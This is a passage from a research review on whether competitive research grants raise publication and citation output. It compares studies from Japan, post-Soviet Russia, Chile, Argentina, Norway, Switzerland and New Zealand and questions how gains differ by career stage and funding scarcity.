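Onishi and Owan claim that money had about three times the effect under the young scientists' scheme as under Scientific Research (B), which mostly funds established researchers. The young scientists' scheme took applicants under 39 (under 37 before 2009) and awarded up to 5 million yen, about $46,000 at the 2019 exchange rate. Scientific Research (B) awarded up to 20 million yen. A third scheme, Scientific Research (C), had the same 5 million yen ceiling as the young scientists' scheme but no age limit.

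| Scheme | Average grant (million yen) | Gain in citations | Gain per million yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young scientists | 2.8 | 37% | 13.3% |
| Scientific Research (C) | 3.5 | 22% | 6.3% |
| Scientific Research (B) | 14.1 | 59% | 4.1% |

Near the funding line, a Scientific Research (B) grant produced the largest gain in citations but ranks last per yen, because it cost five times as much as a young scientist's grant. To match that grant per yen, it would have had to raise citations by nearly 190%. Returns usually diminish as grants get larger, so almost any large grant would do badly on this measure, whoever received it.

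Scientific Research (C) is a fairer comparison because its grants are nearly the same size as those for young scientists. The threefold ratio then falls to about two, and even that is uncertain because the difference between the 37% and 22% gains is smaller than its standard error. Scientific Research (C) has a 50% higher gain per yen than Scientific Research (B), although neither has an age limit, so age limits can't explain the whole threefold ratio. This difference isn't purely due to grant size, though, because applicants to Scientific Research (C) are generally less established.

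Onishi and Owan describe the gain per million yen as a number of extra citations, but their figures match the percentage gain divided by the average grant. If, without a grant, established applicants would have received more than about three times as many citations as young applicants, then Scientific Research (B) added *more* citations per yen. They do not report average citations for each scheme, so we can't check this.

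The comparison also leaves out some of what the larger grants paid for, because it counts only papers with the principal investigator's name on them, as Jacob and Lefgren's study does. Principal investigators in the Scientific Research schemes can share the money with co-investigators, who may have budgets of their own, while the young scientists' scheme didn't allow co-investigators.

They conclude that JSPS may need to spend more on young researchers. The figures support small grants more than they support young researchers in particular, since nobody has tested what a young economist would do with 14 million yen. JSPS has moved in that direction, funding 40.0% of applications to the young scientists' scheme in 2019, up from 30.7% in 2018, so the marginal applicant probably now ranks lower than the people in the study did. But according to JSPS's *Creating New Knowledge* (2025), the current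 scheme for researchers less than eight years past the PhD still has a ceiling of 5 million yen, while Scientific Research (B) still pays up to 20 million.

### Do researchers with fewer resources gain more?

If a lack of resources explains who benefits, gains should be largest for junior people, at less prestigious universities and outside the big cities. Onishi and Owan compared all of these groups. The results by academic post, again near the funding line, were:

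| Post | Gain in papers | Gain in citations |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 11% | 21% |
| Associate professor | 15% | 31% |
| Assistant professor with tenure | 14% | 42% |
| Junior researcher without tenure | 35% | 46% |

The gain in citations is larger at each lower level of seniority, as the resource explanation predicts. However, the gap between professors and untenured juniors is smaller than its standard error, so this order could be due to chance. The professors' gain is distinguishable from zero, unlike the gain Arora and Gambardella found for senior economists in the United States.

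Onishi and Owan conclude that tenured juniors pursue high-impact work, while untenured ones favour quantity because they need publications to get their next job. The results only partly support this. Untenured juniors gained more papers than tenured ones, but they also gained at least as much in citations. The evidence that a grant made tenured juniors more independent is somewhat better. Their papers had about 0.9 fewer authors on average, perhaps because they no longer relied on a senior researcher's money. The young scientists' scheme bans co-investigators, but this probably does not explain the drop, since Onishi and Owan found no clear fall in the number of authors among applicants to that scheme as a whole.

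The comparison between universities fits the resource explanation less well. Citations rose by 11% at the six universities that held the most KAKENHI grants, 41% at the next 19 and 27% everywhere else. Researchers at the top six may gain less because they can draw on university money or join colleagues' projects, but by the same reasoning the universities with the fewest grants should have gained the most, and the middle group gained more. The estimate for the top six is also too imprecise to show that grants there had no effect, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of 36% to a rise of 92%.

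In the full sample, citations rose by 23% for economists in the Tokyo and Kyoto–Osaka–Kobe areas and by 11% for those elsewhere. The resource explanation predicts the opposite. Perhaps a grant achieves more where seminars and potential co-authors are nearby, in which case money adds to an existing advantage instead of making up for a lack of one. Near the funding line, though, the two groups' gains were similar, at 30% and 25%.

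Grants raised citations by 35% in applied fields, such as public finance and economic history, and by 3% in theoretical ones, probably because applied work requires more money. An applied economist may have to pay for data and research assistants, while a theorist can do most projects without a grant. A poorly funded theorist might therefore gain less from a grant than a well-funded applied economist.

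If we treat the groups as independent, none of these differences in citation gains is large enough to rule out chance. Together, they lean towards larger gains for junior researchers, but they don't show that a lack of resources is the reason.

### Competitive grants and novelty

A grant could also raise citations without leading to more original work. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, looked at originality directly, using a survey of researchers in Japan about the projects behind 1,399 papers from 2001 to 2006. The papers covered all the sciences, and the survey's response rate was 27%. The study compared projects with competitive funding to projects that relied on block funding, which universities give to research groups without a competition. A project counted as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the university.

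Wang and colleagues measured novelty from each paper's reference list. For every pair of journals that a paper cited, they calculated

commonness = observed number of pairings ÷ number expected by chance

using all the papers published that year in Web of Science, a large publication database. A paper that cites both a surgery journal and an astronomy journal would contain a very uncommon pair. They ranked each paper's pairs from rarest to most common, took the value a tenth of the way up, and converted it so that a higher score means a more novel paper. An unusual reference list doesn't guarantee a good idea, and a new idea can come with ordinary references.

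Competitively funded papers scored 0.35 higher than block-funded ones, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2.1. They scored 0.60 higher among associate and full professors, but about 0.34 lower among assistant professors. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, though the lower score among assistant professors, taken alone, could be.

Review panels may be less willing to fund unusual ideas from junior researchers, or junior researchers may expect this and propose safer projects. Junior researchers may also become more cautious after winning, because they feel bound to deliver what they promised. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues asked whether each project had gone as planned. If it had, the grant presumably hadn't changed its course, so any difference in novelty should reflect which ideas researchers proposed and panels chose. The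 contrast between junior and senior researchers was 0.79 in these projects and 2.06 in projects that had changed course, which suggests that the selection of safer projects and greater caution after winning both play a part. Wang and colleagues admit that this test relies on strong assumptions. For example, a junior researcher might have changed course because an unusual idea had failed.

This study compares competitive grants with block funding, so the results do not show that winning a grant makes a junior researcher less original than having no money would. A full professor often controlled the block funding for a whole group, and some of the ideas in an assistant professor's block-funded papers may have been the full professor's. Where universities provide no block funding, a junior researcher who fails to win a grant may be unable to do the project.

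## Emergency grants to Soviet scientists, and grants in Chile and Argentina

Early-career researchers usually have less money than established ones, so if they gain more from a grant, it is hard to tell whether career stage or lack of funding explains the difference. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 separated these factors, because it left many experienced scientists with almost no funding. Many leading scientists emigrated and thousands of others left science, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002). In December 1992 the financier George Soros pledged $100 million to support Soviet science and created the International Science Foundation to distribute it.

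*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) studies the foundation's emergency grants, which went to over 28,000 scientists. The detailed figures here come from Ganguli's 2011 working paper of the same title. Each grant was $500 in cash, about a year's salary. The average wage in Russia was then about $26 a month, and some scientists earned $7 or less. Recipients promised to spend most of 1993 on research, but the foundation didn't check, and many used the money for living costs.

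### A funding line made of publication dates

The foundation wanted to pay people within months, so it skipped peer review. To qualify, applicants had to have published three papers since 1988 in international or leading Soviet journals, earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, and worked abroad for no more than three months of that year.

Ganguli compares scientists by the date of the earliest of their three papers, rather than comparing those who had three papers with those who had two, because one paper is a large difference at that level of output. Suppose two physicists each published two papers in 1992. One had also published a paper in 1988, and the other had published one in 1987. Both have three papers, but only the first qualifies, and nobody publishing in 1987 could have known that the date would matter.

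Not everyone who qualified applied, and the foundation's application forms no longer exist, so Ganguli reconstructed eligibility from a publication database. In these data, 26% of scientists just above the line received a grant, compared with 11% of those just below it. After allowing for trends on each side, crossing the line raised the chance of a grant by 13 percentage points. Ganguli therefore used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, with 2,602 scientists.

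### What $500 added

| Outcome | Average just below the line | Effect of a grant (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.65 | +1.91 (0.35) |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.86 | +2.93 (1.36) |
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points (11) |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points (17) |

Over the nine years, a grant added 4.8 papers to a base of 3.5, more than doubling a scientist's output. Ganguli counted people as having stayed in science if they published at least one paper in the period. Keeping people in science explains about half of the gain in 1998–2002, assuming those people published as much as other active scientists near the line. In the first four years, most of the gain came from extra papers by people who would have kept publishing without the grant.

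The gain was largest in 1999–2000, six years after a grant worth a year's salary, and by 2005–2006 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Perhaps the money kept people in research until conditions improved. The foundation also ran other programmes until 1997, and a first grant may have helped scientists get more money from it or from other funders. If so, the 4.8 papers are not the effect of the $500 alone.

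The estimate also magnifies small errors. Scientists just above the line published only 0.8 more papers over the nine years than those just below it. The fuzzy design multiplies that difference, and any error in it, by about seven. Missing records could also inflate the result, because Ganguli could not find 18% of the grant recipients in the publication data. If the study counted all of them as unfunded, the true effect would be about 4 papers.

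The standard errors are probably too small as well, because they group scientists by qualifying year and there are only nine such years. The citation estimate is hard to believe. It implies that the grant led to 41 extra citations in 1994–1997 from about two extra papers, when papers by scientists just below the line averaged three citations each.

Other checks do support a real gain. Ganguli repeated the analysis at a false line, with scientists on both sides having enough papers to qualify, and found no jump in output. A difference-in-differences comparison of 929 scientists closest to the real line found that the output of those who qualified rose by 20% relative to the others, although the result is only borderline significant (p < 0.10). The 20% figure averages over everyone who qualified, including the roughly three-quarters who received no grant, so the effect on recipients would be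 much larger. A large gain is therefore likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Being early-career and being unfunded

The scientists near the line had published their first papers about 17 years before the grants, so being early-career can't explain why they gained so much. They had averaged only about four papers between 1978 and 1986. They don't quite fit this report's definition of established researchers, because the Soviet system paid for science through block funding and nobody had a record of winning competitive grants.

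A researcher might gain from a grant because she is early in her career. The grant might pay for training, let her work independently for the first time, or give her a reputation that attracts later funders, and she has decades to benefit. A researcher of any age might gain because she has no other money, so the first few dollars determine whether the work happens at all. A postdoc in a rich laboratory has only the first reason to gain, while a 45-year-old Soviet chemist had only the second. People often confuse the two reasons because most early-career applicants without a grant have both.

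In the simple model, a researcher with skill A and funding m publishes A√m papers. The Soviet collapse cut scientists' funding but left much of their skill intact. If m falls by 99% and A stays the same, the next dollar adds ten times as many papers as before. The researcher's age matters in this model only if it affects A or m.

Ganguli makes three other comparisons that are relevant to this explanation. Scientists in Moscow had better access to other funders and to jobs outside science, so they should have gained less from a grant. In 1998–2002, a grant added 1.4 papers in Moscow and 3.6 elsewhere. The difference is in the expected direction but slightly smaller than its standard error.

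The foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 top scientists, who had already qualified for the $500. Ganguli matched 1,027 of these team leaders with similar scientists whose teams got nothing. The additional grant raised the leaders' output by about 9%, or roughly one paper over nine years. This fits diminishing returns. But the leaders had to pass the money on to their teams, so the increase may reflect only the indirect benefit of having paid helpers.

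The third comparison concerns people who were probably both early-career and unfunded. The names of the team members are lost, so Ganguli identified 456 likely members who had co-authored papers with the leaders and had published only one paper by the end of 1993. Those whose leader won the team grant were 12 percentage points more likely to publish in 1994–1997, but the difference in 1998–2002 was only 2 points and indistinguishable from zero. Each team member could receive at most $300, and some of these people may have received nothing. Still, there is no sign here that junior scientists gained more than senior ones when both lacked money.

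### What an emergency can show about ordinary grants

Ganguli estimates that the foundation paid about $100 for each extra paper. The figure for an NIH R01 is about $2 million. Much of this gap is due to low Soviet wages, and the $100 excludes the laboratories and salaries that institutes still provided. The estimate also applies only to scientists who had published barely enough to qualify, and most recipients had published more.

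The more important difference is that many Soviet scientists who missed out on a grant had to find another job or leave the country. A professor who loses a grant competition usually keeps a salary, an office and some students, and can apply again next year. Where losing a grant doesn't end a career, grants should produce little of the gain that came from keeping people in science.

The timing was also unusual, because the Soviet collapse left many trained people idle at once, and many of them could return to productive work as soon as they could afford to. A small payment could achieve a lot, as long as conditions improved before the money ran out. In a field that has always been short of money, there may be few trained people waiting, and a year's support may only delay their departure.

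The Soviet case is most informative about researchers of any age whose salary depends on a grant that is about to end. It also suggests that funders should ask applicants what other money they have, since a long publication record doesn't show that they are well funded. It is only weak evidence that an ordinary project grant would double the output of a salaried researcher with no other grant.

### Chile: more papers, but no more citations per paper

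In *The Impact of National Research Funds*, Benavente, Crespi and colleagues (2012) studied ordinary grants from Chile's FONDECYT, which they describe as practically the only national source of research funding at the time. The grants averaged about $50,000 in the 1990s. Reviewers ranked proposals each year, giving 40% of the weight to the researchers' ability and past output and the rest to the project.

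The study compared 886 researchers who first won a grant between 1988 and 1997 with 2,257 who applied unsuccessfully in those years. Their average age was 43. At the funding cutoff, a grant added about 1.9 papers over six years, with a standard error of 0.5. Unsuccessful applicants published 3.1 papers on average, so the relative gain was about 60%.

That estimate assumes that FONDECYT followed the ranking strictly, which it did not. When Benavente and colleagues used a fuzzy design to allow for exceptions, the gain ranged from 3.0 to 6.3 papers, depending on how many applicants they included on each side of the funding cutoff. They treat two papers as the conservative figure.

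Their choice of applicants could bias both estimates. Like Onishi and Owan, they dropped unsuccessful applicants who later won a grant, in their case by 2002, which probably made the grant look more effective. They also dropped winners who received a second grant within six years, which probably removed some of the strongest winners and made the grant look less effective. We can't tell which effect is larger. An earlier evaluation with nearly the same title, *The Impact of National Research Funds*, applied regression discontinuity to projects submitted between 1988 and 1995 and found no significant effect on the number of papers or their quality. The estimated gain in Chile therefore depends a good deal on the sample and method.

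Benavente and colleagues found no gain in citations per paper. Papers averaged about seven citations, so two extra papers of ordinary quality would still add about 14 citations in total. The result suggests that grants led to more work of the same quality.

They suggest that the grants were too small to pay for new equipment or data collection. FONDECYT also required winners to submit their results to an indexed journal before it would close a project. This rule may have produced some of the extra papers without any extra research, because the study counted only papers in an international index that favours work in English. A researcher who published in an indexed journal instead of an unindexed Spanish-language one would appear to have gained a paper.

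### Argentina: a larger effect for young researchers

*Money for Science* (Chudnovsky, López and colleagues, 2008) compared funded researchers in Argentina with applicants whose proposals had passed the quality review but went unfunded because money ran short. Using matching combined with difference-in-differences, it found that grants increased the number of papers researchers published and the standing of the journals they published in, especially for young researchers.

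*The Impact of Funding on Research Collaboration* (Ubfal and Maffioli, 2010) describes the same grants, which the national fund FONCYT awarded in 1998 and 1999. The grants averaged $39,000 a year for up to three years. Output rose from 1.74 papers to 1.94 among 218 funded researchers, while it fell from 1.07 to 1.02 among 105 unfunded ones. A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives a gain of 0.25 papers, or about 15%. These figures appear to be yearly averages, which would make the gain a little over one paper in five years. Benavente and colleagues also put the Argentine effect at about one paper.

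Both groups met the same quality bar, but the winners already published about 60% more than the others, and their reviewers' scores averaged 8.3 against 6.8. Of the funded projects, Ubfal and Maffioli also included only completed ones, which leaves out failures and probably makes the grants look more effective.

The finding about young researchers is also weaker evidence for funding newcomers than it sounds. The grants could not pay researchers' salaries, and applicants needed a permanent income from their institution and were about 49 years old on average. Many of the "young" researchers were therefore probably past the postdoctoral stage and would not count as early-career in this report. They may have gained more because they were younger, or because they had less equipment and fewer other grants than their older colleagues.

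### Does scarce funding predict these results?

| | Approximate grant | Extra papers | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet scientists | $500 | 4.8 in nine years | 138% |
| Chile | $50,000 | 1.9 in six years | 60% |
| Argentina | $117,000 over three years | 1.2 in five years | 15% |
| NIH R01 | $1.7 million | 0.85 in five years | 6% |

The relative gain was largest where money was scarcest and smallest in the United States, where other funders may partly replace a lost grant. But scarcity doesn't explain why Chile gained more than Argentina. Argentina spent a smaller share of its national income on research (0.43% in 2004, against 0.67% in Chile), its scientists also had few other funders, and its grants were larger. Chile's larger gain could be due to differences in method, Chile's rule about journals, or the fact that Argentine applicants already published more, which lowers their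 relative gain.

*Impacto de los Subsidios a la Investigación en la Productividad Científica* (Vazquez, 2015) offers a comparison that doesn't depend on age. It found that later Argentine grants, from the 2004 to 2008 calls, raised output more among researchers outside CONICET, the national research council that employs many of the country's scientists. This would make sense if researchers with less institutional support gain more. But CONICET staff may differ in other ways, such as having fewer teaching duties, so the comparison can't show whether money is the reason.

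## Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand: countries with few funders

Jacob and Lefgren thought that NIH research grants increased the number of papers by only about 6% or 7% because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. That should be harder in a country where one public funder dominates. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand all come close to this, and researchers have estimated the effects of each country's main grants. Applicants in these countries usually keep their salaries when their applications fail, unlike many of the Soviet scientists whose output more than doubled after a grant. A large gain in these countries would therefore be better evidence than the Soviet result that a shortage of funders matters.

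### Norway: a larger gain for experienced researchers

Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023), in *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, studied 13,474 applications by 6,665 researchers to the Research Council of Norway, which they describe as the main funder in every discipline. Reviewers grade each proposal from 1 to 7, and a separate board makes the awards, mostly in order of grade. Adda and colleagues did not know which panel had handled each application, so they estimated the funding line, the grade needed for a likely award. They set it for each programme and year at the average grade that about 85% of funded applications had reached. Crossing the line raised the chance of a grant by about 23 percentage points, and they used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design to estimate the effect of the grant itself.

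In the study's preferred estimate, a grant added 5.1 articles in the second to fourth years after the application. Unsuccessful applicants published 9.1 articles in those years, so the gain was 57%, far above the NIH figure.

They then split the applicants by experience. Researchers at least ten years past their first publication gained 6.0 articles, while those with less experience gained 3.5. The gap of 2.5 articles has a standard error of 1.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.04). The gap is clearer still for publications of every kind, including books and academic lectures, where the more experienced group gained 17.9 and the less experienced group 10.7.

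This is the strongest result so far against the view that junior researchers gain most. Both groups applied to the same funder in the same period, and Adda and colleagues used the funding line to compare winners with losers in each group. The evidence for a junior advantage among NIH applicants under 45 came from ordinary regression, and the differences among Japanese economists were small enough to be due to chance. Norway's result fits the idea that a grant achieves more in a laboratory that already has equipment and staff.

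However, the main estimate does not adjust for the year of application, which is a serious weakness. When Adda and colleagues make that adjustment, the gain falls from 5.1 articles to 1.2, with a standard error of 1.9. The year matters because if people who applied in 2013 published more than those who applied in 2017, and were also more likely to win, pooling the two years would attribute some of that difference to the grants.

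Adda and colleagues responded by looking only at 2014 applicants, so that differences between years could not affect the result. The gain was again 5.1 articles, but the standard error was 4.0 because only 721 observations remained. This is compatible with a true gain of 5.1, 1.2 or zero.

Their other comparisons support the lower figure. Among 2,977 applications graded 6, winners published 1.2 more articles than losers after adjusting for the year, a gain of 11%. An ordinary regression on the full sample, with the same adjustment, gives 1.5 articles, or 16%. Even these estimates may be slightly high. Among the applications graded 6, for example, individual reviewers had given the winners better marks before the panel agreed on a grade. A gain of one or two articles over three years therefore seems more likely than five.

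Adda and colleagues do not report year-adjusted gains separately for experienced researchers and others. If the adjustment lowered both groups' gains by about four articles, experienced researchers would gain about two articles and the others none, so the gap would remain. The gap would shrink if differences between years had inflated the experienced researchers' gain more than the others'.

There are other reasons for caution about the gap:

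- **The period is short.** Papers from a junior researcher's new team may appear only after the fourth year. Adda and colleagues suggest that a grant could even lower a junior researcher's output temporarily, and they call for longer follow-up.
- **The two groups may hold different grants.** Junior researchers probably receive more training grants. Grants for research on any topic added 6.6 articles, compared with 4.3 for grants in programmes with narrower aims. This difference could be chance, but if it is real and senior researchers win more of the open grants, it would explain part of the gap.
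- **The analysis ignores the size of the grant.** If the less experienced group's grants were on average less than 58% as large as the other group's, then the less experienced group gained more per krone.
- **The gap is in absolute terms.** Adda and colleagues do not report how much each group would have published without a grant. If the experienced group would have published more than 1.7 times as much, then the less experienced group had the larger relative gain.

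The less experienced group also includes people nine years past their first publication, some of whom would have had permanent posts. So the result is good evidence that junior researchers do not always gain more papers from a grant, but it does not show who gains more from the same amount of money.

### Switzerland: larger gains for the youngest and oldest

The Swiss National Science Foundation provides by far the largest share of Swiss universities' outside research funding. *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (Heyard and Hottenrott, 2020) follows 8,793 applicants for the foundation's project grants, using data from 2005 to 2019. About 48% of the applications succeeded.

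The first analysis was a regression that allows each researcher a different normal level of output. Principal investigators published 21% more in the year after a funded year than they would have without funding, about 5.6 articles instead of 4.6. Co-applicants, who share the grant, published 11% more.

Heyard and Hottenrott also paired each funded researcher with an unfunded applicant from the same field and year. The two had similar average review scores over the previous four years and a similar chance of funding, estimated from age, sex, institution and past publications. The funded researchers again published about 21% more than their matches in each of the first two years, and 17% more in the third. Heyard and Hottenrott summarize this as about one additional article a year for three years, whereas an NIH R01 added less than one article in total over five years.

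They convert some of these results incorrectly. The matched comparison gives differences in logarithms, which convert to ratios, but they treat the ratios as numbers of papers. They report a ratio of 1.21 as "1.2 articles", which is roughly right only because most of these researchers average about five articles a year. For preprints (papers posted before peer review), they report a ratio of 1.05 as "about one additional preprint", but the true gain is about 5%, or less than a tenth of a preprint.

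The matching may also overstate the effect. According to the model, the average funded researcher had an 82% chance of being funded, so a good match had to be an unfunded researcher with a similarly high chance. Few such people existed, and Heyard and Hottenrott used about 10% of the unfunded researchers as matches more than 160 times each. Such a researcher may have become a head of department, fallen ill or started to wind down her research, and would then publish less for reasons unrelated to funding. Heyard and Hottenrott acknowledge that they could not fully account for such changes.

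The effect of funding on the number of articles differed by age. Funded principal investigators under 45 published 78% more articles than unfunded researchers of the same age, and those over 65 published 115% more. Those between 45 and 65 showed little difference. The youngest group's articles also received about 10% more citations each, while the other groups showed no clear change.

This supports a larger gain for younger researchers, but 78% is probably too high. The average age in the data was about 47, so a large share of the observations must come from people under 45. If they gained 78%, the overall gain could hardly be as low as 21% unless funding reduced output in middle age. But Heyard and Hottenrott report a positive effect at every age.

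The result for people over 65 suggests a possible flaw in the comparison. Many researchers of that age have retired, and those who still hold grants have chosen to carry on. The comparison may therefore mostly separate people who are still working from people who are not, although Heyard and Hottenrott conclude that funding keeps older researchers productive. The same problem could affect younger researchers if those without a grant are more likely to be leaving academia. A grant might have kept some of them in research, but the comparison cannot show how many would have left even with one.

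As with the younger R01 applicants, many of those under 45 would not count as early-career in this report. Heyard and Hottenrott follow researchers only once they have applied for a project grant or held a career grant beyond the postdoctoral level.

A Swiss researcher without a project grant may also have enough money to do research. Core funding, which universities receive without competing for projects, makes up more than 70% of Swiss university funding, and Heyard and Hottenrott note that it lets researchers continue without a grant. They nevertheless attribute their large estimate partly to the foundation's dominance. Because few other grants are available, they could be fairly confident that researchers the foundation didn't fund had no grant from elsewhere. Only 4.2% of the researchers ever held an ERC grant, and most of those had Swiss project money at the same time. Heyard and Hottenrott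 had no data on industry funding.

Applying for a grant may help even those who don't win it. *Simply applying for a competitive grant is a win* (Social Science Space, 2018), by researchers who studied another Swiss programme, reports that preparing a proposal raised applicants' publication rates whether or not they won. Comparing winners with losers leaves out any benefit that both receive, so it could understate what the whole competition adds. It would still correctly estimate what the money adds for people who have already applied.

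### New Zealand's Marsden Fund

The Marsden Fund is New Zealand's main source of competitive money for basic research. It receives about 1,000 proposals a year and funds around 100. Panels reject most of them based on a one-page summary, then rank the full proposals from the remaining teams.

In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (2015), Gush, Jaffe and colleagues compared the funded and unfunded teams behind 1,263 full proposals from 2003 to 2008. They counted everything team members published up to 2012, whether or not it came from the proposed project. After adjusting for past output, they found that funded teams published 6% to 15% more.

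The range depends mainly on whether the analysis adjusts for the panel's ranking. This adjustment normally lowers the estimated effect of a grant, because panels favour people who would publish more anyway. Here it raised the estimate, because highly ranked teams went on to publish slightly less than others with the same past output and funding status. If the rankings are poor predictors of later output, as Gush and colleagues conclude, then winners and losers at this stage were already fairly similar, which makes the 6% estimate without this adjustment more believable. A different statistical model put the gain at 3% to 6%, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

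Comparing only the proposals closest to the funding line gave an estimate of about 12%, but the standard error was about 21 percentage points, so we can learn almost nothing from it.

Because teams overlap and their members apply repeatedly, Gush and colleagues also followed about 1,500 individual researchers. Each grant was associated with 3% to 5% more papers a year for five years. These researchers published about three papers a year, so the total gain was about 0.5 to 0.8 papers. This is close to the 0.85 papers that Jacob and Lefgren found for an R01, although the average Marsden grant was much smaller.

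The estimated effect for individuals is fragile, though. The effect on papers became slightly negative when Gush and colleagues counted all of a researcher's grants since 1996 instead of those from the past five years. The published version, *The effect of public funding on research output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2018), keeps the 6% to 15% range for teams but gives no percentage for individuals, and describes the individual model's results as inconsistent. The team estimate may also be more reliable because the individual model treats project leaders and minor collaborators alike, when a grant probably matters a great deal to the leader and very little to a minor collaborator.

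The Marsden data allow a more direct comparison by career stage than the Swiss data do. Researchers within seven years of their PhD can apply for a Fast-Start grant, worth up to NZ$100,000 a year, while standard grants pay up to about NZ$300,000. Fast-Start applicants compete only with each other. In the second round, about half of them won, compared with 38% of standard applicants.

Output was rising faster among Fast-Start applicants than among other applicants, whether or not they won a grant. Anyone who ignored this could easily mistake a young researcher's normal growth in output for the effect of a grant. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, which pooled medical grant competitions in five countries including Norway, similarly attributed the small apparent effect it found to productive young scientists maturing, not to the money.

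Gush and colleagues found that Fast-Start winners, after allowing for their faster growth, gained about the same percentage as standard winners. Fast-Start winners had published less before applying, so the same percentage probably meant fewer extra papers. But they also received only about a third as much money, so their percentage gain per dollar was about three times as large. Gush and colleagues tested this by relating citations to the size of the grant. Fast-Start grants seemed to achieve more per dollar, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. In the individual data, however, a Fast-Start grant appeared to produce no gain in citations, although this result is borderline.

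As with the Japanese grants, these figures don't show whether a Fast-Start grant achieves more per dollar because the winner is young or because the grant is small.

### A lottery with 88 researchers

All of these estimates depend on assumptions about how winners differ from losers. New Zealand's Health Research Council avoids the problem by drawing the winners of its Explorer Grants at random. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Three reviewers read each proposal without knowing who wrote it, and decide whether the idea is workable and could transform its field. If at least two say yes, the proposal gets a random number, and the council funds proposals in numerical order until the money runs out. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000, or about US$100,000, for up to two years.

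Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers from this lottery for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39). The ratio for citations was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43).

The publication ratio of 0.95 is compatible with anything from a 33% fall to a 39% rise. A gain as large as Norway's 57% or Chile's 60% is unlikely for these grants, and a doubling of output is very unlikely. The result does not rule out the 21% gain in Switzerland, the 6% to 15% for Marsden teams or the 6% for an R01. It also does not rule out that a grant has no effect, or that it lowers output because the winner takes on a risky project that fails. The ratio is therefore no reason to think the grants were useless.

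Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of people, so halving the interval takes four times as many. We estimate that a trial with follow-up and variation like this one's would need about 650 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 21% gain, and about 5,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 7% gain. Comparing the gains of junior and senior researchers would take even more, because the difference between two effects is harder to measure than either one.

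The Health Research Council could not have supplied such numbers. Explorer Grants account for 2% of its spending, and only 86 applications passed review between 2013 and 2019. The council funded 56 of them. In 2016 and 2018 it had enough money for every application that passed, so no applications lost the draw and could be compared with the funded ones. Nearly half of the 30 losing applications came from 2013.

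The trial could also have missed a benefit because losers may apply again and may already have other grants. The scheme is also meant for unusual ideas with a small chance of a major result, and an average count of papers over four years is a poor way to detect such a result. In a summary by HERC, the health economics centre at Oxford, trial co-author Philip Clarke calls the results inconclusive and describes the trial as a proof of concept. The centre is now working with the British Academy, which uses a lottery for its small grants.

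### Does having few funders explain the results?

| | Estimated gain in papers | Difference by career stage |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, preferred estimate | 57% | Experienced researchers gained more papers |
| Norway, adjusted for year | 14% | Not reported |
| Switzerland | 21% | Largest gains under 45 and over 65 |
| New Zealand, Marsden teams | 6% to 15% | Similar percentage gains |
| New Zealand, lottery | −5% (−33% to 39%) | Too small to tell |
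| United States, NIH R01 | 6% (−7% to 19%) | |

One funder is prominent in each of the three countries, yet the estimated gains from a grant range from zero to 57%, so having few funders does not explain the differences. Within Norway, adjusting for the year of application changes the estimate by more than the gap between Switzerland and New Zealand. Differences in method could therefore account for most of the variation.

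New Zealand is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that scarcity makes grants more valuable. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, a summary of the Marsden study by Motu, the research institute involved, notes that New Zealand spends less on research for its size than three-quarters of OECD countries. Gush and colleagues also think, but are not certain, that its basic researchers have fewer alternative sources of funding than Americans do. Yet the estimated gains are only slightly above those for the NIH, or slightly below them if we use the figures for individuals. Switzerland's estimate is higher, even though its generous core funding should make losing a grant matter less.

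A weaker version of the idea could still be right. Most of the estimates from these countries are above the NIH's 6%, as we would expect if fewer unsuccessful applicants found replacement money. But chance could explain much of the difference. The NIH interval includes the whole Marsden range and the Norwegian estimate adjusted for year, and the Swiss estimate is only just above that interval. Method could also matter, since the Norwegian and NIH studies used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, while the Swiss and Marsden estimates come from regression and matching. A convincing test would apply one method to several countries and record what other money the unsuccessful applicants received.

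Rejected applicants can also replace a grant without a second funder, by using university money or co-authors' grants, or by reapplying to the first funder. The average researcher in the Marsden data took part in six proposals between 2000 and 2012 and received 1.2 grants. The Norwegian applicants made about two applications each. The number of funders is therefore only a rough guide to what happens to a rejected project.

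If established researchers in the United States gain little from a grant because it displaces others they could easily have won, they should gain more where there is nowhere else to apply. The gap in favour of junior researchers should then shrink or reverse. Norway's larger gain for experienced researchers fits this prediction, as do, less clearly, the similar percentage gains for the two groups in New Zealand. Switzerland does not fit, since funding there made little difference to researchers aged 45 to 65, who are the most likely to be established. Generous core funding might explain this, because Swiss professors may be able to continue their work without an outside grant.

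## Early-career awards: later output and later funding

If researchers gain most early in their careers, the gains should be easiest to find in awards reserved for people who have just finished a doctorate or have never led a grant. The cases so far offer some support for this. NIH postdoctoral fellowships raised recipients' output of papers by about 19%, and Japan's young scientists' grants raised economists' citations by 37%, though both figures are uncertain. Studies of early-career awards in Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and of ERC grants, mostly find no clear gain in the number of papers, but several find that winners later receive more research funding.

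### First grants from the UK Medical Research Council

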